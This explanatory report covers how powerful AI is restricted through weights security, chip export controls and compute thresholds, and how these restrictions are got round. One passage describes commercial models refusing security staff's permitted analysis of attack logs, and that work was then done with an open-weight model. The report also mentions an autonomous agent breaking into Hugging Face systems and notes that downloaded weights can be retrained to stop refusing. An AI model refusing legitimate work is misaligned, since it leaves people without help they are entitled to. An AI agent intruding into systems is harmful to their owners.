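# Restricting who can build, hold and use powerful AI systems, and how competition and open release undo it

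## What it means to restrict a powerful AI system, and how such systems spread

Restricting an AI system means limiting who can build it, who can hold a copy of it, or who can use it and for what. The debate over restriction concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model may write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer for hours on its owner's behalf. Governments have limited the sale of the chips that such models need, and some developers give only chosen customers access to their strongest models. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Whether a restriction holds depends a good deal on what it limits access to, so this section first describes the parts of an AI system.

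### Models, weights and hosted services

A model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it responds depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. A computer finds these numbers through training, rather than a person writing them by hand. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them.

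The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next comes post-training, in which developers make the model useful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests, using smaller sets of examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute. Training compute is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

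Once a model is trained, its weights are a file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026), which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes far less hardware than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of the decision to release or withhold, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for K3. That many chips would be out of reach for a small hospital but well within reach of a state or a rich criminal group.

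Most people never handle weights. They use a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's machines and users send it requests through a chat window or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. ChatGPT, for instance, combines OpenAI's models with a chat interface, web access and filters. The safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests include refusals, filters and monitoring. Training builds refusals into the weights, but filters and monitoring are part of the surrounding service. Anyone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere therefore avoids the service's filters and monitoring, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

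The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", although their developers usually withhold the training data and training code. Access to closed models also varies. Some developers offer only an app, others offer an API, and a few let customers train a hosted model further without receiving its weights.

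### Building, holding and using

A restriction can limit who can build a model, who can hold its weights, or who can use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes much the same division by analogy with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its "compute security" tracks AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, its "information security" guards the weights, and its "AI security" covers the safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

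Limits on use are the easiest to adjust. A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cap the number of requests, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Restricting possession is therefore close to all or nothing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse that decision afterward. A website may delete its copy of the file, which deters casual users, but other copies remain.

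Limits on who can build powerful models apply before there is a model to guard. They are slow because they act on chips, factories and data centres, and they do nothing about models that already exist. But they reach further than limits on holding or using models, because an organisation that can train its own frontier model needs nobody's permission to hold or use its weights, and it can write its own safeguards or leave them out.

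Toh and Jain argue that the usual debate over open and closed release does not separate how capable any system may become from who may obtain a given capability. Most measures in use address who may obtain it. A cap on training compute can address how capable systems become if it applies to everyone, but a cap that applies only to a rival is another way of deciding who may obtain a capability.

### Five ways a capability reaches someone new

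The simplest way for a powerful AI system to spread is through permitted use. A developer lets someone use the model, directly or through a reseller, and that person has its capabilities for as long as whoever hosts the model allows.

Theft means copying the weights without permission, whether by breaking into the developer's computers or with an employee's help. Nevo and colleagues, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), single out weights for protection because they are the product of the developer's compute, data and research, and a thief may in some cases get the use of all that for a tiny fraction of the training cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though undetected thefts would not be counted.

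In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. This does not require access to the teacher's weights. Researchers have produced strong results with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, though the student was already capable. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it requires a better model to copy from, but it lets developers who are behind catch up partway cheaply.

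In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and control passes to whoever downloads them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. When Willison wrote about the release that day, seven providers were already selling access to the model through one marketplace.

The last route is independent development, in which another organisation trains a comparable model using its own data, chips and ideas. No safeguard on the original model can prevent this.

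| Route | What the newcomer ends up with | Restrictions aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Answers from the model, while the host allows it | Vetting of users, safeguards, release in stages |
| Theft | The full weights, without the host's filters | Security of computers, staff and buildings |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Account checks, limits on bulk requests |
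| Open release | The full weights, free to modify within the licence | A decision or a rule against publishing |
| Independent development | A comparable model of its own | Chip controls, limits on training compute, agreements to slow down |

The routes run in parallel, and a newcomer needs only one of them. In Commey's formula, the newcomer obtains the capability when the fastest route succeeds, at time *T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …), where *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the times each route would take. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding per year (λ₁, λ₂ and so on), independent of the others, the chances add up and the average wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years.

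Some invented figures show how little delay a single barrier may add. Suppose theft would take four years on average, distillation two and independent development two. The yearly rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25, so the average wait until one succeeds is 0.8 years. Perfect security against theft removes the 0.25 and lengthens the wait to one year, a gain of about ten weeks. Real routes are not independent, and a newcomer who finds one shut will probably try harder at the rest, which would make the gain smaller. However, a system obtained by another route may be only a partial substitute. Commey notes that a model can be good enough to find weaknesses in software but not to carry out an intrusion.

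In an incident from July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company's security staff wanted AI help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Commey, who recounts the case, cautions that Hugging Face did not name the providers and that nobody tested the models side by side. Still, the safeguards prevented the staff from using the commercial models for this purpose, and open release gave them a way around the restriction. An attacker blocked by the same safeguards could have downloaded the same open-weight model.

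### Why some people want restriction and others oppose it

The case for restriction usually begins with misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that rival states might turn a lead in AI into military or economic dominance, and that people might lose control of an AI system and be unable to correct or stop it. A more modest argument is that if software maintainers get a powerful model some months before attackers do, they can find and fix weaknesses first.

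Opponents of restriction point to the benefits it takes away. Some safety research requires a model's weights, because an API does not show what happens inside the model. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to another company, and speakers of less common languages can adapt an open model that its developer did not design for them. Tse and colleagues list these benefits along with stronger competition and a wider spread of power. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind their framework, makes the GLM models and so has an interest in open release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises most of the same benefits. Many critics worry most that restriction leaves power with the few who keep access.

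Commey questions whether withholding an AI model gives defenders more time. Well-funded attackers may steal, distil or buy a substitute sooner than a volunteer who maintains free software can get one, in which case withholding the model delays the defender more than the attacker. Whether attackers are quicker is an empirical question, and the rates in Commey's model are illustrative assumptions.

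### Why compute became the favoured point of control

AI development depends on data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A government that wants to limit who can build a frontier model could in principle restrict any of these, but most proposals, and the best-known laws, target compute. Sastry and colleagues gave the standard explanation for this focus in 2024.

Restrictions on AI target compute partly because it matters so much. The amount used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months, and developers kept paying for more because larger training runs reliably gave better models. The other reason is that four properties make compute practical to govern.

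A large training run is hard to hide entirely. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Some data centres could be placed underground or inside other industrial plants, however, and finding one does not reveal what its owner is computing there.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s.

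Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second, but no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

Finally, chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Some steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where some of the paper's authors work. AI chips for data centres also made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule can cover them without affecting phones and games consoles. American export controls on chips rely on these features.

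*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, has several authors who worked at OpenAI, a company that stands to gain if its market becomes harder to enter. In their summary, they call suspicion about this healthy, and they openly acknowledge the weak points of restricting compute. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps rising, so reaching a fixed level of ability takes fewer chips each year and becomes harder to detect or prevent. Some specialised models have never needed many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

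Controlling compute also restricts who can build a powerful model much more effectively than who can possess one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, while a stolen or downloaded copy runs on a few dozen, which are far easier to rent or smuggle. A shortage of chips still limits the scale of use, since serving thousands of users at once takes thousands of chips.

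## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Export controls on chips are the largest attempt so far to limit who can build a frontier model. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The rationale is that a developer with fewer and weaker chips will train weaker models, or train the same models later. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still produces a few percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. But Chinese developers have obtained American chips, or computing time on them, in ways the rules did not cover.

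### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, which start from a performance threshold. The agency's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip above the threshold needs an export licence. But companies can design chips to fall below a fixed threshold. Nvidia sold China the H800 and later the H20, which it had weakened to fall under the limits, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

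The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or neither, which it calls case-by-case review. The starting point matters because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

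The need for a licence also depends on who receives the chip. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs one even for a data centre in Malaysia, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in its May guidance. The United States also restricts exports to firms on a trade blacklist, the Entity List. In September 2025 it extended these restrictions to the firms' subsidiaries, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

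Blocking finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones, so the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Five companies dominate that market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the industry's value added, according to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum. ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and China cannot legally buy them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on some of that memory in December 2024.

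The US government cannot simply order a Dutch or Japanese company to stop selling, but it can persuade that company's government to adopt matching rules, as it did with the Netherlands over EUV machines. It can also use foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

Enforcement gets harder once a chip has left the country. The American Action Forum notes that officials cannot effectively track AI chips at scale. They depend on exporters to check their customers, and the Justice Department prosecutes some of those who evade the rules.

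### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule barred sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The rule also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In October 2023 the agency changed the thresholds to cover Nvidia's H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new ones.

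In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a far broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Nineteen low-risk destinations could buy largely freely, 25 embargoed ones (China among them) could buy almost nothing, and everyone else could buy up to a limit. The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights, covering closed models above a training-compute threshold. It would have restricted who could hold a powerful model as well as who could build one.

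On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

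President Trump loosened controls on China in December 2025 by approving sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the processing power of the H20. Officials hoped that selling this older chip while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation would slow China's push to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The US government would collect 25% on each sale.

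The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. It made chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth eligible for case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received, exports could not delay American orders, the buyer had to screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples of each shipment.

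By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted all H200 shipments to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The loosening of export controls therefore seems to have led to few or no H200 deliveries.

The Commerce Department drafted a new worldwide licensing system, then withdrew the draft in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). In November the department issued a narrower rule that restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

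### The bills before Congress

The executive branch made each of these changes and can reverse them just as easily, but Congress is close to writing several restrictions into law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though it had not yet voted on this one.

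| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips | Attached to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Attached to the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, then apply US controls abroad | Attached to the defence bill |
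| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House, not law |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version set one performance threshold for requiring a licence and another for a ban, and let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed the complaint that it would limit the president's discretion. Eastland reports that the revised version bans Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.

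Negotiators softened the MATCH Act. The original version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing machines they had already sold to China, but the new one would allow servicing with American permission. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so how freely officials grant that permission may matter as much as the limits on new sales.

Nvidia and other companies had objected that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was untested and perhaps infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can locate its chips.

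The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). AI OVERWATCH now also contains provisions on remote access, so it may achieve part of the Act's purpose even if the Senate never takes up the Act.

### How far behind China's chip supply is

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of Claude, puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match those of McGuire, who multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make. McGuire's figures come from a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its output is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic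 doesn't mention that its figures match the generous case, so it may overstate Huawei's output.

Sales in 2026 fit the middle case better. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against the new bills. Doubling that gives 1.14 million for the year, close to McGuire's middle estimate of one million.

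Other estimates are lower still, partly because they count all American producers and not only Nvidia. Feith reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, roughly 1–2% as many. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, puts the share at less than 1%. The exact share is uncertain because outsiders must guess how many chips Huawei makes. Public estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000.

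Annual production does not measure all the compute Chinese developers can use, since they also have older and foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. A ChinaTalk companion article estimated the total from the computing that China's models need and got the same figure. The agreement gives the figure only limited support, because the second estimate depends on how much of its capacity China uses. The companion article calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then multiplied it by five on the assumption that China uses only 20% of its capacity at a time. At 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

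The same article put China's training hardware at about 128,000 H100-equivalents. According to McGuire, a single American data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, holds the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, each at least as powerful as an H100.

Anthropic also cites "one study" for the projection that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

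### How computing power still reaches Chinese developers

Smugglers typically buy chips in the name of a customer in a third country and send them on to China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports on a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones were gone. Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimated that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with about a million that Nvidia delivered legally.

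Enforcement can be slow even when officials have a suspect. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, amid a public scandal over the company's ties to Nvidia.

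Renting is probably a larger source of computing power, and until recently it was largely lawful. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At a quarter, renting would add a third to what China has at home. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, thinks the amount could be higher, since even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60%. The cloud companies do not publish the true figure, so nobody outside them knows it.

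The November 2026 rule restricts this route by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China or other embargoed countries. About 570 chips at the January rule's 21,000-TPP ceiling would reach that limit, and a large training run needs far more. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the agency presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to companies from embargoed countries must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect to continue doing so. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

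The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The agency had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the agency has the authority for every part of the rule.

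Chinese companies also hold chips that they bought before the rules covered them. The million or so Nvidia chips delivered in 2024 were mostly H800s and H20s, and a later ban does not remove them from data centres. Huawei also stockpiled dies, the processors inside finished chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million of them for Huawei's Ascend line in 2023 and 2024, in what McGuire calls illicit production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for chip manufacturers. Huawei's stockpile makes it hard to tell how much of its later output came from Chinese factories.

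Domestic production depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all that capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

But a die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it would not have enough memory. Export controls on memory may therefore limit Huawei more than controls on chipmaking machines do. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, estimates that China is only one generation behind in this memory and predicts that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT will make the next generation in 2027. If that is right, Huawei's output could grow much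 faster than McGuire's middle case assumes.

### Whether controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

Anthropic makes the boldest claim for tighter controls in a paper published in May 2026, which describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has curbed smuggling, closed overseas data centres to Chinese developers, tightened the equipment rules and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has left the gaps open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, find more efficient methods and use its better models to speed up further research.

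At the time of the paper, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". Chan gave a similar estimate of several months or more in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore be a large increase. Anthropic explains why the lead might grow, but does not derive the 12-to-24-month range from an amount of compute. The forecast also depends on several policies working at once, so better enforcement of chip controls alone might produce a smaller lead.

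Anthropic would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers and has little revenue to lose, because it already refuses to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony by its head of national security. It also needs chips that are in short supply. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production limits how fast anyone can add computing power, so a chip that goes to China may be one that an American developer cannot get.

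Nvidia, by contrast, would gain from looser controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese AI chip market at up to $50 billion by 2026. In November 2025, before Anthropic's paper, Huang told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race. One reason he gave was electricity, which Chinese subsidies make so cheap that companies can afford to run less efficient chips, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. Cheap power helps companies that have plenty of poor chips, but it does much less for those that cannot get enough chips of any kind, which most estimates suggest is China's position.

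A better argument against the controls is that they help foreign competitors. Townhall's article is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions under export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions, and the American industry suffered. The article argues that chip controls have given Chinese suppliers the same opportunity. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also observes that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as the controls tightened, and that some developers had begun to train models on them.

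Supporters of the controls answer that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Its main industrial plan and national chip fund were created years before 2022. The Chinese government has also told companies to avoid Nvidia's products even when the United States allowed their sale, though McGuire considers its refusal of the H20 a bargaining tactic. If Beijing would limit purchases of American chips to protect Huawei, allowing more sales would do little to keep China dependent on them.

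Both effects can be real. Controls on finished chips push customers who would have preferred Nvidia to Huawei, while controls on equipment and memory limit how many of them Huawei can supply. The satellite comparison is weaker because foreign manufacturers could build satellites without American parts far more easily than China can replace ASML's machines. But China will have an incentive to replace them for as long as the controls last. The American Action Forum draws on Western controls against the Soviet bloc, which delayed the spread of technology without preventing it, and concludes that Washington should expect only to slow China.

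It is difficult to measure how much the controls have slowed China so far, because Chan attributes the constraint on Chinese developers to limited capital as well as to export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. DeepSeek, which has less reason than Anthropic to praise American policy, has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, notes that the scarcity of compute has also pushed Chinese companies to develop methods that need less of it. Those methods will remain useful even if chips become plentiful.

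## Limits on training compute, cloud monitoring and controls built into chips

Export controls restrict who can buy chips, but they don't limit what a company can train on chips it already has. Several laws and proposals therefore apply to the training run itself. They set a threshold, measured in computing operations, above which a developer must report the run, take precautions or, in the strictest proposals, not start it. To enforce the threshold, a government has to find out how much computing a developer has done. It also has to keep adjusting the threshold as algorithms become more efficient.

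### Counting the operations in a training run

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Parameters are another name for weights. Many large models use only some of their weights to process each token, and these are the active parameters. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

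Training a model with 95 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion). A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that in about a month if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak.

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter or training token counts, so outsiders guess, and small errors multiply. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion of Anthropic's training compute on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that some Claude Opus models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed lower figures in December 2026, he lowered his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total fell by three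 quarters, although the parameter guess fell by less than a third.

The formula also covers only pre-training. Much post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating those attempts takes extra compute. A law therefore has to specify which stages of training count.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

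The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The example model above would exceed the European threshold but fall well below the Californian one.

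These laws use compute as an easy way to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and do not forbid large training runs. A regulator can apply the test before training starts, when there is no model to examine. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give another reason for preferring compute to tests of dangerous capabilities, which is that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of.

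Regulators still depend on developers to report how much compute they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking those reports.

Experts also disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ because the largest training runs keep growing. Anthropic wants to lower the American one. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish argued that a 10²⁶ threshold alone fails to cover some strong models and had left the Hugging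 Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would probably bring more of its own models under the rules than of theirs.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

A threshold in FLOP stays fixed while algorithmic efficiency rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. An older estimate, used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is threefold. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *k* after ln *k* / ln *g* years.

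| A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take only | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | after 11 months | after 18 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | after 15 months | after 25 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | after 31 months | after 50 months |

At the faster rate, a developer in early 2028 could reproduce a model that today just exceeds California's threshold while staying under Europe's lower one. The rates are averages over many models and will not hold exactly for any one capability, but even at the slower rate, a threshold would be out of date within a few years of its adoption.

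Recent disclosures suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high to cover many frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to backslashN, the training compute Kaplan describes includes post-training. The claim covers only most of the models, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

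One alternative is to measure the results of pretraining instead of the computing power used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan replied that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

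A faster fall in loss may still be an early sign that efficiency gains are speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Measures of capability have not accelerated to match, and loss falls with larger training runs as well as with better methods. But if efficiency accounts for much of the change, a fixed threshold will go out of date sooner than the table suggests.

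Developers can also add capability outside the training run that a threshold counts. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, note that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. A developer could also train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one below the threshold. After training, a model can become more capable if its operator lets it use more compute on each answer.

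### Whether efficiency helps followers or leaders

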